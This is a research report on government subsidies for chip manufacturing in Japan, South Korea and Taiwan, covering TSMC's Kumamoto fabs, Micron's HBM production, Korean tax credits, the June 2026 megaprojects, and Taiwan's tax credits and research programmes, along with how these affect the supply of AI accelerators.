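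The 6,000 wafers are a first phase. Newtalk reports that TSMC intends to add capacity if the government provides more support, and that the fab's final size depends on how much it provides. METI has included this support in its budget request for fiscal 2027, but Newtalk does not give the amount.

Japan needs new money for this because it has already promised almost all of its fund for advanced fabs. The seven grants listed in a March 2026 briefing by METI (2026) total ¥2.164 trillion, out of a fund of ¥2.171 trillion ($13.7 billion). NEDO had paid out ¥831 billion ($5.2 billion) by the end of fiscal 2025 and has budgeted the remaining ¥1.33 trillion ($8.4 billion) for fiscal 2026 to 2029. If Japan paid the same share of a $17 billion fab as it had promised for the $12.2 billion one, TSMC would receive roughly ¥290 billion ($1.8 billion) more than the original grant.

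The final capacity in Kumamoto may be higher than METI's figure of 6,000 wafers a month. In March Taiwan's economics ministry, whose permission TSMC needed, approved a 3 nm fab there with a capacity of 15,000. The simplest explanation is that TSMC wants a further subsidy for the other 9,000, though neither government has said so. The reported cost of $17 billion would pay for an even larger fab, making 27,000 to 36,000 wafers a month, if capacity cost as much as at TSMC's new 2 nm fabs in Tainan. Either the site has room to grow well past 15,000, or building in Kumamoto costs far more than in Tainan.

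### Why fewer wafers can mean more computing power

A 3 nm wafer holds many more transistors than one made at an older node. Nvidia's V100 accelerator, which TSMC made at 12 nm in 2017, had 21 billion transistors. The A100 of 2020, a 7 nm chip of almost the same area, had 54 billion, and each of the two similarly sized 3 nm dies in a Rubin has 168 billion. At those densities, 6,000 wafers at 3 nm hold about as many transistors as 48,000 at 12 nm. They hold only about two-fifths as many as 48,000 at 7 nm, which is closely related to the 6 nm process in the old plan.

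The new plan will thus probably yield fewer transistors in total than the old one. It can still add more to the world's AI computing power, because designers of leading accelerators want 3 nm wafers and would have had little use for what Kumamoto was going to make. The newer transistors also use less electricity per calculation, which matters to data centres that cannot get a bigger grid connection. Denser dies also need less of the other scarce parts. Matching the transistors in one Rubin would take about six A100s, each with its own packaging and HBM stacks.

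Even the first phase's 6,000 wafers a month are enough for up to about 190,000 accelerators of Rubin's size, before losses to faulty dies. But TSMC has not committed those wafers to AI, and Kumamoto could instead make processors for phones or self-driving cars. That would still help AI companies indirectly if it freed 3 nm capacity in Taiwan.

The timing limits the benefit more. Wafers that enter the fab in December 2028 will need several months of processing and then, by Epoch AI's timings, about 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship. The first accelerators with Kumamoto dies are unlikely before the second half of 2029. By then the 3 nm fab that TSMC plans to open in Tainan in the first half of 2028 should have been running for over a year. Kumamoto's dies will also need advanced packaging. TSMC is building up its packaging work in Japan, according to *TSMC expands Japan footprint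 with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026). Unless that work includes a full production line, the wafers will have to go to Taiwan or another packaging site.

### Memory from Hiroshima, Yokkaichi and Kitakami

Micron's Hiroshima plant, unlike TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto, already makes a part that AI accelerators need. METI has supported three generations of DRAM there. The first grant, in 2022, was up to ¥46 billion ($290 million) for Micron's 1β (one-beta) generation, which the company has used in its HBM. METI initially expected shipments to begin in spring 2024 but later reported that they began in summer 2023, about nine months early. The second grant, in 2023, was up to ¥167 billion ($1.1 billion) for the 1γ (one-gamma) generation, the first that Micron makes using extreme ultraviolet light. Its first shipments were due in the winter of 2025–26.

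The third grant is much larger. In September 2025 METI promised up to ¥500 billion ($3.1 billion) towards a ¥1.5 trillion ($9.4 billion) expansion. Research money brings the total to ¥536 billion, and TrendForce's *Japan Pledged JPY 536 Billion to Micron, Escalating Global Semiconductor Subsidy Race* (2025) describes HBM as a particular focus. Micron broke ground on 4 July 2026. Its main aim is to raise its output of HBM, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*. The plant will make HBM4 and its successor HBM4E, according to 권 (2026), in *마이크론, 日 히로시마에 14조 투자…차세대 D램·HBM 생산기지 구축*.

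Under METI's schedule, Micron will ship the first chips between June and August 2028, which looks optimistic. Micron won't start moving equipment into the new cleanroom until the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026), and installing the machines and testing the process then takes months. Micron could perhaps meet the date by making the first chips in its existing buildings, but the new cleanroom will probably add little output before 2029.

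METI lists a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month for each of the three projects. The total of 120,000 probably overstates the growth, because memory makers often convert old production lines to a new generation. Not all of the DRAM will become HBM. Micron can also sell ordinary DRAM at very high prices, and METI's published conditions cover continuous production and extra output in shortages but set no minimum share for HBM.

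Hiroshima's importance to world supply also depends on Micron's share of the HBM market, but estimates of that share vary widely. METI put it at 35% in its March briefing, about twice Counterpoint's later estimate of 18%.

Kioxia, a Japanese company, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. METI has promised Kioxia and its American manufacturing partner up to ¥243 billion ($1.5 billion) in two grants. The first, for up to ¥93 billion, supports production of 105,000 wafers a month at a fab in Yokkaichi, which began shipping in February 2023. The second, for up to ¥150 billion, supports 85,000 wafers a month in Yokkaichi and at Kitakami in the north, with shipments from September 2025. The partner was Western Digital until it split off its flash business as Sandisk in February 2025. AI data centres buy a lot of flash to store training data and saved copies of models, but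 it sits in separate drives and is far too slow to replace the HBM beside the processor.

### Which projects can supply AI accelerators?

The table sorts all seven projects by what they make. Capacities, dates and grants come from METI, except in the two Kumamoto rows, which use the plans approved in October 2026.

| Project | Maximum grant, ¥ billion ($ billion) | Product | Wafers per month | First output | Usable in an AI accelerator? |
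|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 476 (3.0) | Logic, 22–28 nm | 45,000 | December 2024 | No |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 732 (4.6), may rise | Logic, 3 nm | 6,000 at first | December 2028 | Yes, if AI companies get the wafers |
| Micron Hiroshima, 2022 | 46 (0.3) | DRAM, 1β | 40,000 | Summer 2023 | Yes, as HBM |
| Micron Hiroshima, 2023 | 167 (1.1) | DRAM, 1γ | 40,000 | Winter 2025–26 | Yes, as HBM |
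| Micron Hiroshima, 2025 | 500 (3.1) | Next-generation DRAM | 40,000 | Mid-2028 planned, 2029 likelier | Yes, as HBM |
| Kioxia, 2022 | 93 (0.6) | Flash memory | 105,000 | February 2023 | No, storage only |
| Kioxia, 2024 | 150 (0.9) | Flash memory | 85,000 | September 2025 | No, storage only |

Before TSMC changed its plan, about a third of the grant money was for projects that could supply major parts of an AI accelerator, all of them Micron's. TSMC's switch to 3 nm raises this share to two-thirds, or ¥1.45 trillion ($9.1 billion). But most of that money is for capacity that will not start producing until mid-2028 or later. The two projects that can already contribute, Micron's first and second, account for only a tenth of the fund.

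TSMC makes the base dies under SK hynix's HBM4 on a 12 nm process, so the 12 nm production that Kumamoto is giving up has one use in AI. But there is no sign that TSMC planned to make base dies there, and the plant's stated customers were mainly Japanese.

A separate fund supports older kinds of chips and the suppliers of machines and materials. METI had approved 26 projects under it by September 2025, with grants of up to ¥426 billion ($2.7 billion). Some recipients make things that every accelerator needs, such as blank wafers (SUMCO) and substrates (Ibiden and Shinko Electric). Others, such as Toshiba, Rohm and Renesas, mostly make chips for cars, power supplies and industry. The supplier grants could matter for AI if substrates or blank wafers became as scarce as memory.

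TSMC's newest venture in Kumamoto, a joint company with Sony announced in August 2026, will make image sensors from 2029, mainly for smartphone cameras, so it will not add to the supply of AI accelerators. The two companies plan to invest ¥747 billion ($4.7 billion), according to Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture* (2026).

### What has changed in Kyushu

The local effects are large and came quickly. *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that chip output in Kyushu has risen about 60% since TSMC announced its Kumamoto expansion, and that investment and hiring have also grown sharply. A Development Bank of Japan survey cited by METI found that manufacturers' investment in the region rose 80.3% in fiscal 2023 and fell 3.4% the next year, a two-year increase of about 74%, compared with 19% for Japan as a whole. JASM employed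 about 2,400 people by April 2025, and more than 240 companies had decided to open or expand chip-related sites in Kumamoto prefecture. Kikuyo, the town beside the fabs, expected so much extra tax revenue that it made lunches free at its eight primary and middle schools.

Forecasts of the total benefit are less reliable. In September 2024, Kyushu Financial Group, which owns local banks, estimated an economic effect of ¥11.2 trillion ($70 billion) over the ten years from 2022. The estimate covered the prefecture's whole electronic-device industry, including Sony and Mitsubishi Electric, and was published when TSMC still planned to produce 48,000 wafers a month at the second fab. Two-thirds of the estimate came from chip-related production, so a smaller and later fab could lower it, although a 3 nm wafer sells for several times the price of one made with an older process.

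Wang found that Kyushu's own companies have so far received only a limited share of the extra spending. The subsidy's conditions did little to prevent this, because JASM can meet its target for local purchases with goods from Tokyo or Osaka, or from an American supplier's Japanese factory. Small firms in Kumamoto also have to pass long quality tests before they can sell to a chipmaker.

None of these figures measures the supply of AI chips. Kyushu's extra output so far is largely older logic chips, image sensors and power chips. Regional figures also don't show whether TSMC would have built the same capacity in another country. Micron's DRAM, the only subsidised output in Japan that already goes into AI accelerators, is missing from the Kyushu figures because Hiroshima is on a different island, Honshu.

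## How does South Korea support its memory makers?

The AI boom has made the two main HBM makers, Samsung and SK hynix, extremely profitable, so South Korea gives them little cash. Instead, it lets them subtract part of their investment from their tax bills, offers them cheap loans, and provides land, power and water for their fabs. The government proposed spending ₩3.4 trillion ($2.3 billion) on chips in 2027, about a seventh of what Japan has committed to Rapidus. Companies, mainly Samsung and SK hynix, have announced ₩881 trillion ($595 billion) of new plants.

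### Tax credits for equipment and research

The K-Chips Act is the popular name for a series of changes to South Korean tax law. In March 2023 parliament raised the tax credit for investment in chipmaking equipment from 8% to 15% for large companies. In February 2025 it raised the credit again, to 20% for large and mid-sized companies and 30% for small ones. A company that invests more than its average for the previous three years can also claim 10% of the excess. Research spending earns a credit of 30–40% for large companies and 40–50% for small ones. These rates, and the other uncited rules and figures below on tax credits, loan packages and the National Growth Fund, come from background knowledge and need checking.

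Suppose Samsung buys ₩10 trillion ($6.8 billion) of machines for a new production line. With a 20% tax credit, it can take ₩2 trillion off its tax bill. A rural development surcharge takes back a fifth of that, so Samsung keeps ₩1.6 trillion ($1.1 billion). The credit does not cover land or buildings, but machines account for most of the cost of a modern fab.

A production line for HBM earns the same percentage credit as one for phone memory, so the companies decide what to build. The government does not choose which projects get the credit, whereas Japan's METI approves each project.

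The value of the credit depends on how much profit a company makes. Large companies must pay at least 17% of their taxable income in tax, whatever credits they hold. The top rate is about 25%, so credits can remove at most a third of a very profitable company's bill in a year. Companies can carry unused credits forward for ten years, but the credit gives memory makers no immediate help in a slump, when they are most inclined to cut investment. Samsung's parent company made an operating loss of ₩11.5 trillion ($7.8 billion) in 2023 and owed no corporate tax, so it had nothing to subtract the credit from.

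In August 2026 the government proposed another tax credit, for production in South Korea. It would cover six industries, including chips, and give more to factories outside the capital region, according to *반도체 등 6대 첨단산업 '국내생산세액공제' 신설… 지방 생산 시 혜택* (안, 2026). Memory makers may gain little from it, because the government wants to support products that South Korea is still weak at making.

### Cheap loans behind large totals

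In May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced a ₩26 trillion ($18 billion) package for the chip industry. About ₩17 trillion was for low-interest loans from the state-owned Korea Development Bank, and ₩1.1 trillion was for a fund that invests in smaller chip companies. The remaining ₩7.5 trillion or so was budget money for roads, water, power, research and training.

In April 2025, an interim government raised the total from ₩26 trillion to ₩33 trillion ($22 billion), at least ₩20 trillion of which is loans. The state also agreed to pay 70% of the companies' share of the cost of burying power lines to the chip clusters in Yongin and Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul.

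If the bank lent ₩20 trillion at one percentage point below the market rate, it would lose only ₩200 billion ($135 million) a year in interest. It would lose more if borrowers defaulted, but Samsung and SK hynix are very unlikely to.

The National Growth Fund, which President Lee Jae Myung's government launched in December 2025, is larger still. It is supposed to invest ₩150 trillion ($101 billion) over five years. The Korea Development Bank raises half of this by selling government-guaranteed bonds, and banks, pension funds and other investors are meant to supply the rest. The original plan set aside ₩20.9 trillion ($14 billion) for chips and ₩30 trillion for AI. About a third of the fund is for low-interest loans, a third for financing infrastructure, and a third for buying shares, either directly or through other funds.

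| Support | Budget money | Loans and investments | Forgone tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Chips Act | None | None | 20% of equipment spending, 30% for small companies |
| 2024 package, ₩26 trillion ($18 billion) | About ₩7.5 trillion | About ₩18 trillion | Not in the total |
| 2025 package, ₩33 trillion ($22 billion), including the 2024 one | Up to ₩13 trillion | At least ₩20 trillion | Not in the total |
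| National Growth Fund, ₩150 trillion ($101 billion), all industries | About ₩1 trillion in 2026 | Nearly all, half of it private | None |

The tax credits are probably the most valuable support for Samsung and SK hynix, although they have no announced total, because both companies can borrow cheaply without the state's help. The state's loans matter more to their smaller suppliers.

### The Semiconductor Special Act and the 2027 budget

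The Semiconductor Special Act became law in February 2026 and took effect on 11 August. It creates a committee under the president to plan chip policy and lets the government designate chip clusters. National and local governments can pay 50–100% of the cost of building and running the infrastructure in a cluster, as 권 reported in *대통령 직속 반도체특위 신설* (2026). They can pay the full cost of backup systems and of facilities that make supply chains more stable or workplaces safer. If a cluster needs a ₩1 trillion ($680 million) water pipeline, its chipmakers might therefore pay anywhere from none to half of the cost.

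The government will give preference to clusters outside the capital region, which includes Seoul and surrounding Gyeonggi Province. Most of the country's chip industry is in Gyeonggi, and the province's 31 cities and counties protested in June against a draft of the rules that would have excluded the region altogether. Under the final version, the government only has to consider other regions first. Lee Je-young, a member of Gyeonggi's provincial council, argued that chipmakers benefit from being close to their suppliers and workers, and that spreading fabs out would make the country less competitive. His remarks appear in *이제영 경기도의원, 경기도 반도체 메가 클러스터 지원 조례안 본회의 최종 통과* (양, 2026), a piece of council publicity.

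Chip companies also wanted research staff to be exempt from the 52-hour limit on the working week, but parliament removed the exemption from the bill before passing it. The Institute of Semiconductor Engineers, an academic society, thinks the limit makes South Korean research less competitive, according to 이 (2026), in *'반도체 특별법' 본격 시행*. The unions oppose an exemption.

The act also sets up a special account, separate from the rest of the budget, that ministries can spend only on chips. In September the government proposed putting ₩2.6 trillion ($1.8 billion) into this account in 2027. Total spending on chips would rise from ₩1.3 trillion ($880 million) in 2026 to ₩3.4 trillion ($2.3 billion), according to *정부, 3대 메가프로젝트 전폭 지원* (이, 2026). Kim Yang-paeng, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, said earlier chip programmes had involved only ₩90 billion to ₩1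 trillion in government support.

Parliament passed the budget on 2 December and left the special account at ₩2.6 trillion. The industry ministry controls ₩2.1 trillion ($1.4 billion) of it, according to *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화* (박, 2026). The ministry's budget also includes ₩1.5 trillion ($1.0 billion) for a new chip cluster in the southwest, which is more than the government spent on the whole chip industry in 2026. Another ₩700 billion ($470 million) will subsidise large companies in any industry that invest outside the capital region. This subsidy is the closest the budget comes to a Japanese-style grant. The state would pay part of the cost of equipment when a leading company moves to the regions, according to *내년 예산 800조...당정, '반도체 특별회계' 만든다* (라, 2026).

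Some in the industry think South Korea should offer larger direct grants. An academic quoted by 이 said that South Korea's reliance on tax breaks and infrastructure left a wide gap with the United States and Japan. The United States agreed to give Samsung up to $4.7 billion for its investment in Texas, about twice South Korea's entire chip budget for 2027. But a country's grant can change where a company builds a fab without changing how much it builds, and Samsung and SK hynix already make most of their memory in South Korea.

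### The June 2026 megaproject

On 29 June 2026 President Lee announced three "megaprojects" for chips, AI data centres and physical AI, which means AI that controls robots and other machines. The heads of Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, stood beside him. The chip plan has four main parts, according to 전 (2026), in *정부, 서남권에 메모리 팹 4기 구축…5년 내 생산 능력 2배로 키운다*:

- Samsung and SK hynix will each build two memory fabs in the southwest, near the city of Gwangju, for a total of ₩800 trillion ($541 billion).
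- Companies will invest ₩81 trillion ($55 billion) in packaging plants in the central Chungcheong region, including plants for HBM.
- The two companies will finish their clusters in Yongin three to four years earlier than planned.
- South Korea will double its capacity to make memory within five years.

Doubling capacity in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. Most of that growth will have to come from Yongin and other existing sites, because the site for the southwestern cluster is still an air base. The government linked the doubling to faster construction in Yongin and elsewhere in the capital region (Yi, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*). Under the old schedule, SK hynix needed 12 years to complete its part of Yongin and Samsung needed seven. The new plan is to build the production lines at the same time instead of one after another.

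For AI chips, the work at Yongin thus matters more in the next few years than the ₩800 trillion for the southwest. The packaging plants could also matter sooner, because every HBM stack has to be packaged. Samsung plans to expand HBM packaging in Cheonan and Onyang, where it already has plants. But the plans to double capacity and build new fabs include no commitment to make a particular amount of HBM, and investors worry that so much new capacity could cause a glut of memory.

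News reports gave very different totals for the megaprojects, mostly because they counted different things.

| Published total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ₩800 trillion ($541 billion) | The four memory fabs in the southwest |
| ₩881 trillion ($595 billion) | The four fabs and the packaging plants |
| ₩896 trillion ($605 billion) | ₩15 trillion more than the fabs and packaging plants, probably for smaller chip projects |
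| "More than $576 billion" | About ₩890 trillion at the exchange rate in June, so probably the chip projects only |
| ₩1,558 trillion ($1.05 trillion) | All three megaprojects |

The dollar total comes from *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (South China Morning Post, 2026), a Reuters story that also says the ₩800 trillion includes suppliers' investment. The largest total is the government's own, reported in Theresia's *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (2026). It includes ₩550 trillion ($372 billion) that SK, the energy and retail company GS and the internet company Naver plan to spend on data centres. Subtracting that and the ₩881 trillion for chips leaves ₩127 trillion ($86 billion) for physical AI and everything else.

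SK Group also announced its own total of ₩1,100 trillion ($743 billion), which overlaps with the others. Half of the southwestern fabs and all of the data centres would come to only ₩950 trillion, so SK must also be counting other projects, probably including Yongin.

Almost all of this is company money. The state's main new promise was to spend more than ₩30 trillion ($20 billion) over 15 years on next-generation chips, or about ₩2 trillion ($1.4 billion) a year. The ₩800 trillion for the southwest equals almost nine years of TSMC's investment at its 2026 rate, so the companies will probably spread it over a decade or more. They can also change their minds if memory prices fall. Lee acknowledged the risk at the announcement and said he wanted real plans, not the empty promises of the past.

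### Power, water and land

The state may help new fabs most by providing what chipmakers cannot easily buy. A fab needs constant electricity and large amounts of very pure water, and 전 reports that growth around Seoul has used up much of the power, water and land available there. Even a company with plenty of cash can wait years for a transmission line, because the line has to cross other people's land and the company cannot force the owners to accept it.

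The government plans to supply Yongin with 14.7 gigawatts of power by 2041, as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce and about 15% of the country's peak demand in recent summers. Much of it will come from power stations on the east coast and in South Chungcheong on the west coast. The state will upgrade existing transmission lines and put new ones underground to reduce opposition from residents. Yongin's water will come from dams that also serve the capital region, and its fabs will have to recycle more of it.

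The southwest has more room to grow. It has plenty of solar and wind power and a nuclear plant, and Lee gave its water and renewable energy as reasons for choosing it. The government wants to supply the new cluster with 650,000 tonnes of water a day by 2030, roughly what two million people use at home, which will require new pipelines from nearby dams and other sources. At the June announcement, the head of K-water, the state water company, promised that the company would take responsibility for the supply. The government also plans to put more capital into K-water and the heavily indebted state power company, Kepco. This spending helps chipmakers but may not appear in the chip budget.

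The site is an 8.3-square-kilometre military air base in Gwangju. The government intends to move the base by 2028, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *메가특구법, 연내 제정·전담 조직 신설…주 52시간 예외 결론 유보* (2026). It also wants to halve the time needed to prepare the industrial complex and to pay up to 100% of its infrastructure costs, according to 박 and 이's *메가특구 지정해 규제 풀고 인프라 구축 비용 100% 지원* (2026).

SK hynix's experience in Yongin suggests that this schedule is optimistic. The company announced that cluster in 2019 and wanted to start building in 2022. Environmental reviews, payments to landowners and disputes between local governments over water delayed construction of the first fab until February 2025. If the southwest took as long, construction of its first fab would start in 2032. The government has more control over an air base than over private farmland, and it is now willing to pay for nearly everything,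 so it may well move faster. But even if the base moves on time in 2028, the companies will need years to build and equip a fab, so the southwest is unlikely to produce much memory before the early 2030s.

Industry is divided about the Gwangju site. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, called Gwangju the leading candidate for the company's next chip site and praised its power, water, workers and infrastructure incentives. However, he was speaking beside the president, and his statement was not a commitment. One industry source said many people had doubted the cluster would ever be built, but the 2027 budget had shown the government was serious. Samsung's vice chairman, Jun Young-hyun, asked for a single office to handle all permits quickly. The Korea Semiconductor Industry Association thinks the new law's success depends on how fast the state provides power and water.

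The government hopes to speed up construction with a law on special industrial zones. It would offer companies in these zones about 320 exemptions from regulations, including those on building density, environmental reviews and worker housing. Local governments and companies would choose the exemptions they wanted and could request others not on the list. A related change to the law on industrial sites would let officials handle permits, compensation and design at the same time. The government aims to prepare a chip complex in five years instead of more than ten, according to *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026). 김 also found that officials could not say how many of the 320 exemptions were new.

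The bill has become a dispute over working hours. The ruling Democratic Party introduced two versions in October, only one of which includes exemptions from labour law. That version could exempt the top 3% of research staff from the limit on working hours and let companies keep temporary workers for four years instead of two. Employers want these changes, but the country's two main union federations want the party to drop them (권, *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영*, 2026). In November seven political parties and 83 civic groups called for the withdrawal of the whole bill, which they consider a gift to big business at residents' expense (박상혁, *"기업엔 특혜 주는데, 주민 지키는 장치 없다"*, 2026).

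Progress in parliament has been slow. On 3 November the ruling party voted in the steering committee to set up a special committee for the bill, and the opposition walked out (Edaily, *운영위, 초광역특구 특위 구성*, 2026). By 27 November, 150 days after the megaproject announcement, the review had not begun (정, *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다*, 2026). The government wants to designate at least one zone in each region in the first half of 2027. Some work can go ahead despite the delay, because the Semiconductor Special Act already lets the state pay for infrastructure and the 2027 budget contains the first money for the southwest.

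### The state earns far more from chips than it spends on them

Memory prices have risen so much that South Korea now collects much more tax from its chipmakers than it spends on supporting them. Samsung and SK hynix together sold roughly $130 billion (₩195 trillion) of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, based on Counterpoint's total and TrendForce's market shares. If half of that was profit taxable in South Korea, corporate tax at 25% would come to about ₩24 trillion ($16 billion) for the quarter, seven times the chip budget proposed for all of 2027. Even if tax credits reduced the rate to the minimum of 17%, the quarter's tax would be almost five times that budget.

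The tax credits are also far larger than the budget. If three-quarters of the ₩800 trillion for the southwest goes on equipment and parliament keeps the 20% credit in force, the companies would save ₩120 trillion ($81 billion) in tax, or ₩96 trillion ($65 billion) after the rural surcharge. The state would then contribute about an eighth of the cost of the fabs through the tax system alone. This is a smaller share than the 40% Japan offered TSMC in Kumamoto, but the amount would be nearly five times Japan's whole fund for advanced fabs.

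These sums show that Samsung and SK hynix can pay for new fabs from their own profits, and that the state could afford to spend much more on power lines and pipelines if a lack of them were delaying construction. The tax the companies pay does not mean that South Korea treats them harshly, since profitable companies pay tax in other countries too.

The government plans to save part of the windfall in a new Future Response Fund. The fund will receive tax revenue above a benchmark based on average growth over the past ten years, according to *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026), a Reuters story published by Business Standard. For example, if one year's benchmark were ₩400 trillion and the state collected ₩500 trillion, the extra ₩100 trillion would go into the fund. The government could draw on the fund in weaker years to make up for lost revenue.

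The government proposed a fund of ₩162.3 trillion ($110 billion), almost 50 times its chip budget, though some of the money comes from other sources. The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt. Under the compromise of 2 December, the government can change the fund's spending plans by up to 20%, instead of 30%, without asking parliament, and can use surplus money to redeem government bonds (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). Parliament also cut the fund's 2027 spending from ₩45.4 trillion to ₩39 trillion ($26 billion) (조, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*, 2026).

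Little of that ₩39 trillion is likely to reach chipmakers. The fund is meant to support the megaprojects as well as young people's jobs, housing and families, regional development, and education. The industry ministry's programmes, which cover all industries, account for only about ₩830 billion ($560 million) of the fund's spending.

Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains beyond the tech* (2026) warns that the windfall could disappear from 2029, just as the southwestern cluster would need its most expensive infrastructure. Whether the state can then keep its promises will depend partly on how much of the fund it has saved.

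## How does Taiwan support its chip industry?

Taiwan spends even less public money on chipmakers than South Korea. Its main chip programme averages under $1 billion a year and pays for research and training, not fabs. But the state created TSMC in 1987, and it still finds the land, water and electricity for the company's new fabs. Tax credits saved TSMC NT$62 billion ($1.9 billion) in 2025, about 3% of its pre-tax profit. A separate rule is meant to keep TSMC's newest process nodes in Taiwan, while a 2026 trade agreement encourages the company to build in the United States.

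### How the state created TSMC

In 1973 the government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory meant to move the economy beyond textiles and assembly work. ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976, sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn it, and opened a small demonstration fab the next year. The process was already old, but Taiwan now had people who knew how to run a fab. Some of them left in 1980 to start United Microelectronics, the first chip company to come out of the institute. The same year, the government opened a science park in Hsinchu, close to ITRI and two universities, where companies could rent prepared land and pay less tax.

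Morris Chang, a former executive at Texas Instruments, became head of ITRI in 1985, and officials soon asked him to start another chip company. Chang proposed a foundry, which would make only chips designed by other companies. Most chip companies then manufactured their own designs, so a foundry had few obvious customers, and most of the foreign chipmakers Chang approached declined to invest. The state's development fund supplied about 48% of the capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. Taiwanese businesses supplied the rest, some of them only after officials pressed them. The new company, TSMC, started work in a fab that ITRI had built.

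The state later sold most of its shares in TSMC. Its National Development Fund still holds about 6.4% of the company and one of the ten board seats, according to TSMC's 2025 annual report. The stake was worth about NT$2.5 trillion ($78 billion) at NT$1,510 a share, the price TSMC used to value share-based pay in its 2025 accounts. The fund's share of TSMC's 2025 profit was about NT$110 billion ($3.4 billion), which is more than the state gives the company in tax credits. TSMC kept most of that share to reinvest.

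### What the tax credits are worth

Article 10-2 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, often called Taiwan's chips act, offers two tax credits from 2023 to 2029, according to PwC's *Corporate* (2025), a guide to Taiwanese company tax. A company can subtract from its tax bill 25% of its spending on "forward-looking" research and 5% of its spending on new equipment for advanced processes. South Korea's credit for equipment is 20%. On $10 billion of equipment, a Taiwanese chipmaker would save up to $500 million and a South Korean one up to $2 billion, before South Korea's rural surcharge.

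Few companies are large enough to qualify. They must spend at least NT$6 billion ($190 million) a year, and at least 6% of their revenue, on research. To claim the equipment credit, they must also spend at least NT$10 billion ($310 million) on advanced machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese 'CHIPS Act'-equivalent law enacted*. Taipei Times (2023) argued that the law would have little effect because very few local firms could meet its conditions. The economics ministry had by then lowered the research threshold from a planned NT$10 billion, but the finance ministry worried about losing revenue. Officials pointed out that makers of electric vehicles, 5G equipment and satellites could apply, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan 'Chips act' sets R&D spending at NT$6 billion*.

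Taiwan's *Industrial Innovation Statute* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025) also limits how much a company can save. It caps each credit at 30% of the year's tax bill and all credits together at 50%. A company's tax after credits must also normally equal at least 15% of its income. For example, a company that earns NT$100 billion and owes 20% of it in tax, or NT$20 billion, could claim up to NT$10 billion in credits under the caps. But it must still pay NT$15 billion, so it can use only NT$5 billion. In this simple case, credits can remove at most a quarter of the bill, compared with a third in South Korea.

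TSMC's accounts show what all its tax credits were worth, without separating those under Article 10-2 from the rest.

| TSMC, worldwide | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | NT$1,406 billion ($44 billion) | NT$2,042 billion ($64 billion) |
| Income tax credits | NT$47 billion ($1.5 billion) | NT$62 billion ($1.9 billion) |
| Credits as a share of pre-tax profit | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Income tax after credits | NT$233 billion ($7.3 billion) | NT$326 billion ($10.2 billion) |
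| Tax as a share of pre-tax profit | 16.6% | 16.0% |
| Grants from foreign governments | NT$75 billion ($2.3 billion) | NT$76 billion ($2.4 billion) |

The tax credits raised TSMC's 2025 net profit from about NT$1,653 billion to NT$1,715 billion, a saving equal to roughly 5% of its capital spending. More generous credits probably wouldn't help TSMC much unless parliament also lowered the 15% minimum tax rate, because the company's overall rate is already close to it. Comparing the two rates is imprecise, since the minimum applies to the Taiwanese company and the overall rate comes from accounts for the whole group.

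TSMC received more in grants from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in 2025 than it saved through tax credits. The grants mainly paid for property, buildings and equipment, according to Taiwan News. TSMC is also one of Taiwan's largest taxpayers. It paid NT$202 billion in tax worldwide for 2024, nearly 95% of it in Taiwan, as Chen and Hsiao report in *TSMC reports US$6.63 billion in global tax payments for 2024*.

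### Money for research and AI

The Taiwan Chip-based Industrial Innovation Program is supposed to spend NT$300 billion ($9.4 billion) from 2024 to 2033. That is little more than half of what Japan has already committed to Rapidus. It is also less than half of TSMC's profit in the second quarter of 2026, which was $22 billion (AP, *Taiwan Chipmaker TSMC Pledges Another $100B to Expand U.S. Chipmaking*, 2026).

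The programme mostly funds work that companies might neglect. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026) describes two projects that run from 2024 to 2028. The first buys equipment for seven university chip institutes and sets up a line to test manufacturing steps for processes below 1 nm. It also pays for a pilot line at ITRI where start-ups can have small batches of chips made. The second develops chip-design software, a market that a few foreign companies dominate. Officials see an opening in tools for advanced packaging, where existing software is less mature. The programme has also funded work less closely related to AI. DIGITIMES reports that about NT$4 billion ($125 million) went to 33 chip projects for medicine and farming, all using older processes.

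Spending started slowly. The government planned NT$12 billion ($375 million) for 2024 (AI Taiwan, *Taiwan to secure tech advantage with NT$300 billion chip innovation program*), and the cabinet proposed NT$12.2 billion ($380 million) for semiconductors in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2024). If the second figure covers the whole programme, annual spending would have to almost triple to reach NT$300 billion by 2033. DIGITIMES gives the total as NT$200 billion, but the cabinet repeated the NT$300 billion figure in September 2026.

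The government's other large programme, the Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects, mainly helps Taiwan use AI. It covers applications, computing centres and new technologies such as quantum computing. Planners expected to take up to NT$100 billion ($3.1 billion) from a national development fund, according to Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan Today's *President Lai attends opening of national cloud computing center* (2025) describes one of the first results, a national computing centre in Tainan. The cabinet wants to spend NT$40.6 billion ($1.3 billion) on the projects in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan lifts 2027 tech budget, studies new TTA site in BSTP*.

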